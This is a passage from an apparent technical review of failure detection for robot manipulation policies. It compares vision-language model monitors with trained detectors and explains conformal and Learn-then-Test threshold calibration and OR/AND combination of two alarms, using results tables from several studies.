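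Zhou and colleagues created three kinds of anomaly in simulation: the gripper stayed open when it should have grasped an object, the object slipped out of the gripper, or the robot carried a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk caddy. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. RC-NF, in the last row, is a much smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained on successful demonstrations to recognise how the robot and the objects normally move together.

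| Scorer | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The three VLMs performed similarly, whereas Agia and colleagues found large differences between models in 2024. All three detected failed grasps and dropped objects well, but they did no better than guessing on wrong-compartment anomalies. This is hard to see in the averages, because they weight each kind of anomaly by its number of tasks, and the wrong compartment accounts for only 3 of the 23 tasks. With equal weights, GPT-5's average falls from 0.85 to 0.77.

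A robot that moves smoothly to the wrong place is a clear case of a task-progression failure, which is what the slow tier is supposed to catch. Such failures are probably common, since misread spatial phrases were a typical cause of failure for the two VLAs in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*

The test may still understate what the models could do. The frames were only 256 by 256 pixels, and the prompt instructed the models to assume the objects were correct and focus on how well the robot was moving. A robot that steadily carries a book to the wrong compartment is moving well, so this instruction may have led the models to miss the error. RC-NF also had the advantage of training that included 50 demonstrations of each task, whereas the VLMs had only a written instruction. All three VLMs date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

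Two general weaknesses of VLMs could explain such results. The first is poor modelling of time. Judging progress requires knowing the order of events, but *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports that many models rely on "static shortcuts", linking visible objects to likely answers without modelling time. A monitor that similarly associated an open lid with failure would often be right at the last query and wrong halfway through.

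*What's the Catch?* (2026) introduces a more direct test, TimeCatch, which creates anomalies by reordering a video's frames without altering the frames themselves. No single frame reveals the anomaly, so a model can find it only by comparing frames over time. The benchmark draws on two synthetic and two real-world datasets, none of which consists of robot rollouts. A robotics team could run the same kind of test by shuffling the frames of its own recordings. If the monitor still gave the same verdicts, it would probably not be using the order of events.

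The second weakness is perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, including some on tracking objects and reading text. Ordinary people answer them easily, but the paper reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out spatial arrangements from pictures, found that misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image caused more of the models' mistakes than any other problem, including faulty reasoning. If robot monitors fail in the same way, clearer evidence, such as sharper frames or a second camera, will help more than additional reasoning in the analysis stage.

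### Training a model on failures

Another approach is to train the VLM on examples of robots failing. These examples are scarce because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and collecting failures on purpose is slow and can damage equipment. Researchers therefore create failure examples from successful demonstrations.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind AHA, an earlier failure-detection model. AHA's developers altered successful attempts at 79 tasks in RLBench, a simulator of tabletop manipulation, by introducing one of seven types of error. Six were control errors, such as an incomplete grasp or a wrong rotation, and the seventh was choosing the wrong object.

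Grislain and colleagues created failure examples for their own model, I-FailSense, by altering only the instruction. For example, they paired a recording of a robot turning a block to the right with the instruction to turn it to the left. The robot's motion is flawless, so the model can recognise the failure only by comparing the motion with the instruction. This method works with any set of labelled demonstrations, including real ones, and targets the kind of error that the VLMs missed in the wrong-compartment test. I-FailSense adds small classifiers to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. These classifiers take their input from the VLM's internal layers, and their votes are combined with the VLM's own to produce the answer.

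Pacaud and colleagues combined both methods to train Guardian, a model with 8 billion parameters. In simulation, they altered a single step of a successful attempt, for instance by keeping the gripper open or making it close beside the object. For real footage, they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing appeared to have happened. They also created faulty written plans. They gave a larger VLM the correct answer for each example and had it write an explanation. The training set contains about 31,000 examples.

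*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model that learns from many examples labelled only as success or failure and a few with explanations. Success-or-failure labels are the cheapest for companies to collect. A warehouse's system logs may record which attempts failed, but only a person can write down why. In ARMOR, a separate output classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and the language model writes the explanation. The model then revises both over several rounds and returns the version with the highest confidence.

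The table compares the accuracy of each trained model with that of the best untuned model in the same study. The rows for Guardian exclude the questions about written plans.

| Trained model | Test | Footage | Trained | Best untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | CALVIN, wrong instructions | Simulated | 91% | 69% (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| ARMOR | RLBench-Fail | Simulated | 92% | 56% (Claude 3.7) |
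| ARMOR | Maniskill-Fail | Simulated | 99% | 63% (Claude 3.7) |
| I-FailSense | DROID, wrong instructions | Real | 74% | 75% (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| ARMOR | Sparrow-Fail, warehouse | Real | 73% | 65% (Claude 3.7) |
| ARMOR | ARMBench, warehouse | Real | 73% | 65% (Claude 3.7) |
| Guardian | RoboFail | Real | 86% | 80% (GPT-4o) |
| Guardian | RoboVQA | Real | 85% | 79% (GPT-4o) |
| Guardian | UR5-Fail | Real | 77% | 77% (GPT-4o) |

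Training added between 21 and 37 percentage points on simulated footage, but at most about 8 on real footage. One likely reason is that the simulated tests contain the same few scripted errors as the training data, whereas real failures are more varied. UR5-Fail is the most realistic of Guardian's three tests, because its failures come from a policy running on its own rather than from a person steering the robot into errors. Guardian only equalled GPT-4o on that test, although it is much smaller and a team can run it on its own hardware. The untuned models in the table are from 2024 and early 2025, so current general-purpose models may have closed some of the remaining gaps.

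Gains are larger when a trained model is compared with itself before training. Training raised the accuracy of Guardian's underlying model, averaged over questions about execution and plans, from 65% to 78% on RoboFail and from 73% to 83% on UR5-Fail. Both simulated and real examples were necessary for these gains. Training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy on RoboVQA from 75% to 66%, and training on real footage alone lowered accuracy on UR5-Fail from 73% to 68%.

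AHA, which learned only from simulated failures, reached 64% on RoboFail, well below the 80% of the untuned GPT-4o.

I-FailSense caught 89% of the failures in a test that Grislain and colleagues built on AHA's recipe, compared with about 70% for AHA. This gain is much less impressive than it looks because the test contained 400 failures and no successes, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. The same version of I-FailSense tended to give that answer on unfamiliar images. In real footage from DROID, its published scores imply that it flagged 92% of the mismatched attempts but also 68% of the correct ones. Its accuracy reached 74% only after Grislain and colleagues trained its classifiers on real footage.

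Results from two studies fit the view that perception, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck. Pacaud and colleagues found that using several camera views instead of one raised accuracy on execution failures from 72% to 83%, while training the model to write out its reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 83%. In ARMOR, repeated revision mainly improved the explanations. A simpler version without revision detected failures with 90% accuracy on RLBench-Fail, compared with 92% for the full system.

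### Finished attempts and attempts in progress

These trained models were all tested on recordings of finished attempts, or finished parts of attempts. Guardian compares images from before and after a step, and I-FailSense receives a few frames from the whole recording, arranged in one picture. The last frames usually show whether the robot succeeded. Halfway through a rollout, the model has to forecast what the policy will do next. An accuracy of 86% on finished attempts therefore does not measure how well the same model would recognise a stall after 11 seconds.

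Guardian partly avoids the problem by dividing the task into short steps and judging each one when it ends, which is early enough for the robot to try again. In Close Box, this would mean checking the first side lid before the robot moved on to the next. This requires a system that plans in explicit steps and signals when each is complete, like the one Pacaud and colleagues used. A VLA that follows a single instruction from start to finish may not provide such signals. A robot that stalls within a step may never signal its end, so the monitor still needs a time limit.

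Pacaud and colleagues tested this arrangement on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. After each alarm, the robot could replan and retry, up to three times. In half the attempts, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

| Monitor | Successes without interference | Successes with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
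| Guardian's underlying model, untrained on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

With interference, even the untrained monitor nearly tripled the number of successes, since so many attempts were failing that most alarms were probably justified. Without interference, the robot did worse with the untrained monitor than with no monitor. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the monitor being poor at distinguishing success from failure. Its false alarms may have made the robot redo steps it had already completed.

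## Setting an error-controlled threshold on the model's verdict

STAC produces a number, so a team that wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. Sentinel's VLM monitor produces only "ok" or "failure", so it has no threshold to adjust. Rewording the prompt changes the error rates, but unpredictably. In Cover Object, Claude's false-alarm rate ranged from 7% to 23% over three versions of the same prompt. In the dissertation, Agia proves a false-alarm bound for STAC alone and acknowledges that Sentinel offers no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

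A team can control the VLM's errors by getting a graded score from the model and calibrating a threshold on that score, or by leaving the verdict unchanged and measuring how often it is wrong.

### Getting a number out of the model

The model's score does not have to be an accurate probability, because conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives typical failures a score of 0.99 and typical successes a score of 0.90. The model is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.95 still separates the two groups well. Overconfidence is a problem when many successes and failures get the same extreme score, because no threshold can then separate them.

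The most direct score is the probability of the answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, the small unit of text it writes at each step. If "failure" has a probability of 0.7 when the verdict is due and "ok" has 0.2, the score is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. This works poorly with Sentinel's prompt, where the verdict follows a written analysis. Once the model has written that the lids are open and the time is up, "failure" is almost certain to come next, however unclear the image was. Averaging the probability over several separately written analyses would recover some of that uncertainty, but it multiplies the number of queries.

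Access to token probabilities can also be a problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to describe videos but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them, because the older model's interface reveals these probabilities. The paper also found that a VLM's raw probabilities over multiple-choice answers were significantly overconfident, especially when the instruction was ambiguous or none of the options was right.

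A team can instead ask the model to state its confidence, as Zhou and colleagues did on a scale from 0 to 10. This works with any model, but whole numbers on that scale allow only eleven values, and the model may use just a few of them.

The share of "failure" votes from several queries is another option. It is coarser still, because three votes can only give 0, 1, 2 or 3. In Cover Object, this leaves three possible alarm rules:

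- **At least one vote.** The false-alarm rate is at least 23%, the rate of the worst single prompt, and would be about 40% if the prompts erred independently.
- **At least two votes.** This is the majority rule, with a measured false-alarm rate of 7% and a detection rate of 85%.
- **All three votes.** The false-alarm rate is at most 7%, but the detection rate is at most 76%, the rate of the least sensitive prompt.

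A team that tolerates 5% false alarms would have to require all three votes, which would lower the detection rate by at least nine percentage points. More samples would give a finer scale.

The model can also estimate how much of the task is complete. The failure score is then how far this estimate falls below that of a typical successful rollout at the same elapsed time. Agia notes that VLMs that rate progress could serve as failure detectors, but cites earlier work showing that they need fine-tuning to be reliable. The score also depends on the model identifying the goal correctly. If it mistakes the wrong compartment of a desk caddy for the right one, its progress estimate will look normal.

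A trained classifier gives the most finely graded score. In I-FailSense, each of the three added classifiers outputs a probability. Grislain and colleagues round each one to success or failure and count the VLM's own answer twice, so that answer stands unless all three classifiers contradict it. Rounding discards most of the information needed to set a threshold. Averaging the three probabilities would preserve it and let a team adjust the threshold for a new camera without retraining. On real footage from DROID, one version flagged 68% of the correct attempts. A higher threshold would have reduced those false alarms but missed more failures.

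### Calibrating the highest score of each rollout

With any of these scores, a team can apply the conformal rule to the whole monitor:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the frame rate, the times of the queries and the way votes are combined.
2. Record successful rollouts and run the monitor on each recording at exactly those times.
3. Keep the highest failure score from each rollout and derive the threshold from these scores.
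4. In use, raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

The last step matters when scores are coarse. The table shows two invented sets of 50 successful rollouts with three votes per query. For a 5% target, the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

| Most "failure" votes at any query | Rollouts in set A | Rollouts in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
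| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Threshold** | 2 votes | 3 votes |
| **Resulting rule** | Alarm on 3 votes | Never alarm |

The two sets differ by one rollout, but the monitor works only with set A. If the team using set A also raised an alarm on scores equal to the threshold, it would interrupt 6 of its 50 successful calibration rollouts, or 12%, and the 5% bound would no longer hold.

The clock in Sentinel's prompt can also raise the scores at the end of a slow but successful rollout. If these late scores set the threshold for the whole rollout, a score that would be suspicious after eight seconds may not trigger an alarm.

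A threshold that varies over time is a possible remedy. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the version used in *SAFE*. The average score of successful rollouts at each moment determines the threshold's shape, and the spread of their scores determines its margin. A conformal step sets its overall height so that the score of a new successful rollout stays below it throughout with the desired probability.

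A varying threshold does not necessarily detect failures better than a constant one. Podolinsky and colleagues tested both on their own detector, which reads the VLA's activations, with a 20% target on familiar tasks. The constant threshold caught 73% of failures by the labelled failure time and the varying one caught 54%, with similar false-alarm rates of 19% and 18%. Their detector did not receive the elapsed time in a prompt, so a VLM monitor that does might benefit more from a varying threshold.

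Calibration takes many queries but little robot time. Fifty rollouts, each queried 20 times with each of three prompts, require 3,000 model calls. The team can make these calls on recorded video after the robot has finished, as Agia and colleagues did when they evaluated their detectors. If the team later rewords a prompt, it can rerun the monitor on the same recordings.

### Errors over repeated queries

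Calibrating single queries would not control how often the robot stops. If each query wrongly returns "failure" 3% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 queries is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

The true figure depends on how the errors cluster. Using the highest score of each rollout avoids having to guess how they cluster, because the calibration recordings already contain errors clustered as the model produces them.

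An experiment on robot control shows why repetition affects the two kinds of error differently. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a VLM planner gives short commands to a VLA, such as putting a banana in a bowl. In one version, another VLM query checks whether the robot has completed the command, and if it has, the planner chooses the next one.

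Hu and colleagues made this check as accurate as they could by giving the model simulator data on which objects were touching. They then corrupted its answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. In one set of tests, the errors marked unfinished commands as complete, and in the other they marked completed commands as unfinished.

At a 10% error rate, the robot's success rate rose slightly. At higher rates, declaring unfinished commands complete reduced success drastically, while overlooking completed ones had only a moderate effect. A false "complete" makes the planner move on immediately, whereas an overlooked completion only delays the robot until the next check. Even if each check misses half of the completions, the chance of missing the same one four times in a row is only 6%. The planner may also correct some premature switches by looking at the scene and repeating the command, which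 could explain why a 10% error rate did no harm.

A failure monitor acts on the first "failure" verdict, so each further query adds a chance of a false alarm but also another chance to catch a failure that earlier queries missed. This favours a strict threshold. Suppose that each query detects only 30% of stalls and raises a false alarm 0.25% of the time. If errors are independent, ten queries after the robot stalls would detect 97% of stalls, while the chance of at least one false alarm over a 20-query rollout would be about 5%.

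Real detection rates will probably be lower. Hu and colleagues drew each corrupted answer independently, but warn that a real checker's errors may persist over time. A VLM that mistakes an open lid for a closed one will probably do so again a second later, because the image has barely changed. If errors were perfectly correlated across queries, ten queries would still detect only 30% of stalls.

### Certifying a yes-or-no verdict

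A team that leaves the verdict as "ok" or "failure" cannot choose its false-alarm rate, but it can put an upper limit on it. It runs the monitor on $n$ successful rollouts and counts those with at least one "failure" verdict. If the true false-alarm rate is $F$, the chance of seeing no false alarms at all is $(1-F)^n$. Any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

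$$F \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In Push Chair, GPT-4o raised no false alarms in ten successes. The formula gives a limit of 26%, so a monitor that interrupts one good rollout in four could plausibly have produced this perfect record. (The 31% in the previous section is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction.)

The table gives the number of successful rollouts needed to support a lower limit with 95% confidence.

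| False alarms observed | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The majority vote in Cover Object had a measured false-alarm rate of 7%. The published rates imply three false alarms in 43 successes, which is only enough data to support an upper limit of about 17% on the true rate.

These figures assume that the team fixes the monitor and the number of rollouts before counting. If it tries five prompts on the same recordings and reports the best one, luck will make that prompt look better than it is. A simple correction is to require 99% confidence for each of the five, which raises the number of clean rollouts needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 90. The team can instead choose the prompt on one set of rollouts and test it on another. Agia and colleagues appear to have chosen a VLM for each simulated task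 using their test rollouts, so the simple formula does not strictly apply to those results.

The same calculation works for missed failures. GPT-4o missed one of the ten failures in Push Chair, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

### Bounding missed failures

Setting a threshold that limits misses requires labelled failures. The basic method mirrors the one for false alarms. The team records $N$ failed rollouts, takes the highest failure score from each, and ranks these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position $(N+1)\delta$, rounded down, and the monitor raises an alarm at that score or above. The probability of missing a new failure of the same sort is then at most $\delta$. A 5% bound requires at least 19 recorded failures.

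In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) prove a stricter kind of bound, which requires the alarm to come in time. They consider robots that estimate their position with a vision network, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A fault begins when the error in the estimate exceeds what the controller can tolerate. A separate anomaly score is supposed to detect the fault, and the robot must switch to a backup plan no later than the first faulty step.

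For calibration, Sinha and colleagues stop each recorded run at its first fault and store the anomaly score from that moment. During operation, the monitor compares the current score with the stored ones. It stays silent only if nearly all the recorded faults had higher scores, and it breaks ties at random. With $N$ recorded faults and a chosen risk $\delta$, the chance of having raised no alarm by the time a fault begins is at most

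$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The middle term grows as the sample gets smaller. To keep the first two terms within 5%, the team needs at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the bound.

The last term is the penalty for distribution shift. $P$ is the distribution of the robot's state, its estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault during calibration, and $P'$ is the corresponding distribution in use. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ assign to the same event. For example, if the aircraft is far from the centre line in 10% of calibration faults but in 40% of faults in use, TV is at least 0.3, which raises a nominal 5% bound to at least 35%.

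Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions. The distance is zero if the environment stays the same and the team collects its calibration data with the controller it will use, switching to the backup plan at each true fault. The term therefore shows how much harm a shift could do, but gives no way to measure the shift in a new building or with a new object.

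Applying this method to a VLM monitor would require a failure time for each rollout. This time is easy to label when a gripper drops an object but difficult to label for a stall. When the arms first stop, the video contains almost no evidence of failure, so a threshold low enough to guarantee an alarm at that point would also stop many good rollouts. A more practical target is an alarm within, say, ten seconds of the stall.

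The earlier rule limits only false alarms, and this one limits only misses. There may be no threshold that satisfies both limits, because one sets a minimum and the other a maximum.

### Testing both error rates together

Podolinsky and colleagues address this conflict with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method for finding settings that meet several targets at once. Their version has six steps:

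1. Choose a limit on false alarms, such as 20%, a minimum share of failures to catch by the labelled failure time, such as 35%, and a confidence level, in their case 90%.
2. List the candidate thresholds in advance. They used 181.
3. For each threshold, count the false alarms among the calibration successes and the timely alarms among the calibration failures.
4. For each target, calculate how likely such good counts would be if the threshold only just missed the target. Keep the larger of the two probabilities.
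5. Accept a threshold only if this probability is very small. They searched upwards from 40 starting points, and each search ended at the first threshold that failed. To allow for the number of searches, they divided the 10% risk of error by 40, which gives a cutoff of 0.25%.
6. Choose the accepted threshold with the most timely detections. If there is none, report that the detector cannot meet the targets.

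With a calibration set of 80 successes and 100 failures, the targets of 20% and 35% allow at most 6 false alarms and require at least 50 timely detections. The ordinary conformal rule with a 20% target would let 15 of the 80 successes score above the threshold. Learn-then-Test is stricter because it gives 90% confidence that the particular threshold chosen meets the targets, whereas the conformal bound holds only on average over calibration sets.

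Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method in the same 14 simulated runs as the conformal rule. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With the targets of 20% and 35%, the method found an acceptable threshold in 7 runs. Both targets held on familiar tasks in all seven. On new tasks, where the theory gives no guarantee, the false-alarm limit held in five of the seven and the detection target in four.

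The table compares the average rates with those of the conformal rule. "Caught" means detected by the labelled failure time.

| Method and false-alarm target | False alarms, familiar | Caught, familiar | False alarms, new | Caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal, 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

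Podolinsky and colleagues emphasise that Learn-then-Test meets its targets on new tasks far more often than the conformal rule does. The last row suggests that this is because Learn-then-Test starts well below its target. With a 20% target, it chooses about the same operating point as the conformal rule with a 10% target, and its false-alarm rate rises by a similar amount on new tasks but stays below 20%. The comparison also favours Learn-then-Test because its averages exclude the seven runs in which it found no threshold.

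The method still guarantees a minimum detection rate on familiar tasks and shows before deployment when a detector is too weak for the job, neither of which a lower conformal target does. A 10% false-alarm limit did not pass in any of the 14 runs, even when paired with the lowest detection target tried, also 10%.

Guaranteeing both rates also guarantees a minimum share of correct alarms. With the targets of 20% and 35%, this minimum was 71% in the benchmark, where about 58% of rollouts failed. For a policy that fails in 9% of rollouts, as on the familiar boxes in Close Box, the same targets would guarantee a minimum of only 15%.

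The main obstacle is a lack of data. On the real arm, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for each calibration, too few to certify any pair of targets in at least half of the runs. Even with no false alarms in 14 successes, they could not certify a false-alarm limit below 35% at their cutoff of 0.25%.

A VLM monitor with three votes could need somewhat less calibration data, because there are only three thresholds to test. Dividing the 10% risk by 3 instead of 40 reduces the number of successful runs without a false alarm needed to certify a 20% limit on the false-alarm rate from 27 to 16. The coarse scale of the votes makes conformal calibration awkward but is an advantage here. The team would still need labelled failures to certify the detection rate.

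### Calibrating an overconfident verifier

Yuan and colleagues calibrated a VLM for a related task, choosing among possible actions before the robot moves. Their robot's diffusion policy proposes ten action sequences. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a VLM describes these outcomes in words. In a second query, a VLM compares the descriptions with the user's instruction and assigns a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above".

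Uncertainty-aware policy steering, the method of Yuan and colleagues, keeps every option whose probability passes a calibrated threshold, whereas an uncalibrated system would carry out the most probable option. If one action remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the policy later learns from the correction.

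The model makes two or three such choices per task, and each depends on what the robot did before. Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, just as a failure monitor needs one score per rollout. For each of 80 calibration sequences, they take the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option at any choice. They aim to keep all the correct options in 85% of sequences, so they set the threshold at the 12th lowest of the 80 values.

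The model is still overconfident after calibration. If it often gives a correct option a probability of only 1%, the threshold falls to about 1%, and many wrong options also pass. The robot then asks unnecessary questions instead of confidently doing the wrong thing.

To reduce these questions, Yuan and colleagues changed how they obtain the probabilities. They first ask the VLM to list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. The model then rates the options separately for each meaning, and the final probabilities are the average of these ratings, weighted by how likely each meaning is. Suppose the user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed actions use the right-hand hole. A direct query strongly favours the right-hand hole, but if the VLM first lists the possibility that the user is left-handed, some probability shifts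 to "none of the above".

With conformal calibration, these probabilities met the 85% target in one simulated and two real tasks, and the robot asked fewer questions than it did with the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step before stating its confidence, it overestimated how ambiguous the instructions were, and the robot often asked a question in nearly every case.

Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in 20 trials. Forewarn is an earlier system that also uses a VLM to choose actions but does not calibrate it.

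| Task | Clear instruction, Forewarn | Clear instruction, calibrated | Ambiguous instruction, Forewarn | Ambiguous instruction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 13 | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Cup in bin (real) | 16 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Block in hole (real) | 13 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Almost all of the gain comes from ambiguous instructions, where the robot can ask what the user wants. The samples are small. The 85% target applies to the whole mixture of situations, so if clear and ambiguous instructions were equally common, a system could meet it by handling all of the clear ones and 70% of the ambiguous ones correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the written descriptions match what the actions would do, so it does not cover mistakes by the world model or the VLM that describes its predictions.

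A failure monitor could use the same idea by keeping each verdict, "ok" or "failure", that passes the threshold. If both pass, the robot could pause and ask a person, which is less disruptive than abandoning the task and safer than continuing despite the uncertainty.

### What voids a calibration

A calibrated threshold applies only to one combination of model, prompt, query schedule, policy and environment. Changing the VLM can have a large effect, as the difference between Claude and GPT-4o in Cover Object shows. A new version of the same model may have a smaller effect, but a cloud provider can introduce one without telling its customers. The team should therefore request a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

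Replaying the stored calibration videos at regular intervals can also show whether the model has changed. With 50 successes, all with different scores, and the threshold at the second-highest score, exactly one video should exceed it. Some variation is normal if the model samples its answers at random, but a jump to six or seven videos would suggest that the model has changed. The same test shows the effect of a new prompt. Changing how often the monitor queries the model also requires recalibration.

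Replaying old videos cannot show the effect of a new policy or new scenes. When Yuan and colleagues trained their policy on human corrections, they recalibrated the VLM because the policy now proposed different actions. A team that moves its robot to another kitchen needs new successful rollouts from that kitchen, and failed ones too if it wants to bound the rate of missed failures.

Ordinary operation will not supply clean data for this purpose. When an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the rollout would have succeeded, so false alarms are hard to count. The rollouts that do finish are biased toward low scores, and recalibrating on them alone would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. To avoid this, the team has to let some rollouts continue under supervision after an alarm and record how they end.

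## Combining two alarms by OR or by AND

Calibration controls the errors of one detector, but a two-tier monitor must combine the alarms of two detectors into one decision. Sentinel uses the either-alarm rule (logical OR), which stops the robot if at least one detector fires. The both-alarm rule (logical AND) stops it only if both fire. The two rules can give very different combined error rates for the same detectors.

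### The error rates of a pair

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the false-alarm rates of the two detectors, and let $F_{12}$ be the share of successful rollouts in which both fire. The sum $F_1 + F_2$ counts those shared rollouts twice, so

$$F_{\text{either}} = F_1 + F_2 - F_{12}, \qquad F_{\text{both}} = F_{12}.$$

The overlap $F_{12}$ is between zero and the smaller of the two individual false-alarm rates. The either-alarm rule therefore has a false-alarm rate between the larger of the two rates and their sum, and the both-alarm rule has one no higher than the smaller rate.

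For failed rollouts, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the shares that each detector misses, and $M_{12}$ the share that both miss. The either-alarm rule misses a failure only if both detectors miss it, whereas the both-alarm rule misses it if at least one does:

$$M_{\text{either}} = M_{12}, \qquad M_{\text{both}} = M_1 + M_2 - M_{12}.$$

If either alarm is enough (OR), the combined system misses no more failures than the detector with the lower miss rate does alone. If both alarms are required (AND), the combined miss rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' miss rates.

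These bounds hold whether or not the detectors are independent. Independence gives exact values because the overlaps become products, $F_{12} = F_1F_2$ and $M_{12} = M_1M_2$. The table uses two invented detectors with false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% and miss rates of 20% and 30%.

| How the errors overlap | Either-alarm: false alarms | Either-alarm: misses | Both-alarm: false alarms | Both-alarm: misses |
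|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same rollout | 15% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Independently | 14.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 44% |
| As much as possible | 10% | 20% | 5% | 30% |

When false alarms are rare, independent detectors almost never raise them in the same rollout, so the sum of their false-alarm rates is a good estimate of the rate under the OR rule. Overlap matters more for misses. A second detector that misses 30% of failures could catch all the failures the first one misses or none of them, depending on how much their misses overlap.

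The formulas also imply that $F_{\text{either}} + F_{\text{both}} = F_1 + F_2$, and the same is true of detection rates. If a paper reports the rates for each detector alone and for one of the two rules, a reader can calculate the other rule's rates by subtraction.

### What each tier added in Sentinel

Agia and colleagues tested only the either-alarm rule. The last column of the table gives the both-alarm results that follow from their figures. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

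| Test | STAC | VLM monitor | Either-alarm rule | Both-alarm rule (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% | 76%, 2% |
| Close Box, mostly task-progression failures | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% | 58%, 0% |
| Cover Object | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% | 9%, 3% |
| Push Chair (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 70%, 0% |

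In the second row, the combined false-alarm rate is 14%, the sum of the two detectors' rates. The published rates correspond to 35 successful rollouts, with one false alarm from STAC and four from GPT-4o, all in different rollouts. If the detectors were independent, STAC's single false alarm would have an 89% chance of not overlapping with any of GPT-4o's four, so the lack of overlap is not evidence of an unlucky pairing.

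In the first row, the combined rate of 13% is slightly below the bound of 15%, but the apparent overlap between false alarms may be an artefact. STAC's results are averages over three random seeds, while the rates for GPT-4o and the pair are consistent with a single set of 55 successes, with five false alarms from GPT-4o and seven from the pair.

The detectors' misses were close to independent. In the Close Box test with mostly task-progression failures, STAC missed 18 of 52 failures and GPT-4o missed 6. If the misses were independent, about 2.1 failures would be missed by both detectors, and the actual number was 2. In Cover Object, both missed 4 of 34 failures, compared with an expected 4.4. This is good evidence that a VLM and a consistency score have different blind spots, although the samples are small.

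Whether the second detector was worth its false alarms depended on the test. In the Close Box test with erratic failures, STAC already caught nearly every failure, so adding the VLM raised the detection rate by one percentage point and the false alarm rate by about seven. In Cover Object, STAC added little to the VLM. It caught one more failure but interrupted about two more successful runs, which lowered overall accuracy from 90% to 88%. STAC was most useful in the Close Box test with mostly task-progression failures, where it caught four failures that GPT-4o missed and added one false alarm. A designer who knew which failures to expect could sometimes do better with a single detector, but using both is safer when the type of failure is unknown.

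The Push Chair test consists of only 20 rollouts, so it can be set out in full.

| | Failed rollouts | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors fired | 7 | 0 |
| Only STAC fired | 1 | 1 |
| Only GPT-4o fired | 2 | 0 |
| Neither fired | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 |

Sentinel and GPT-4o alone each classified 19 of the 20 rollouts correctly. Adding STAC caught the one failure that GPT-4o had missed but also interrupted one success. Sentinel detected all ten failures, but with so small a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. GPT-4o's true false-alarm rate could be just as high, even though it raised no false alarms on the ten successes.

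STAC also made detection faster. Under the either-alarm rule, the robot stops at the earlier of the two alarms, so a fast detector helps even with failures that the VLM would eventually catch. In the Push Chair test, the average detection time was 12.9 seconds for GPT-4o alone and 9.6 seconds for the pair. In the test with resized boxes, where most failures were task-progression failures, adding STAC cut the average from 22.0 to 12.2 seconds.

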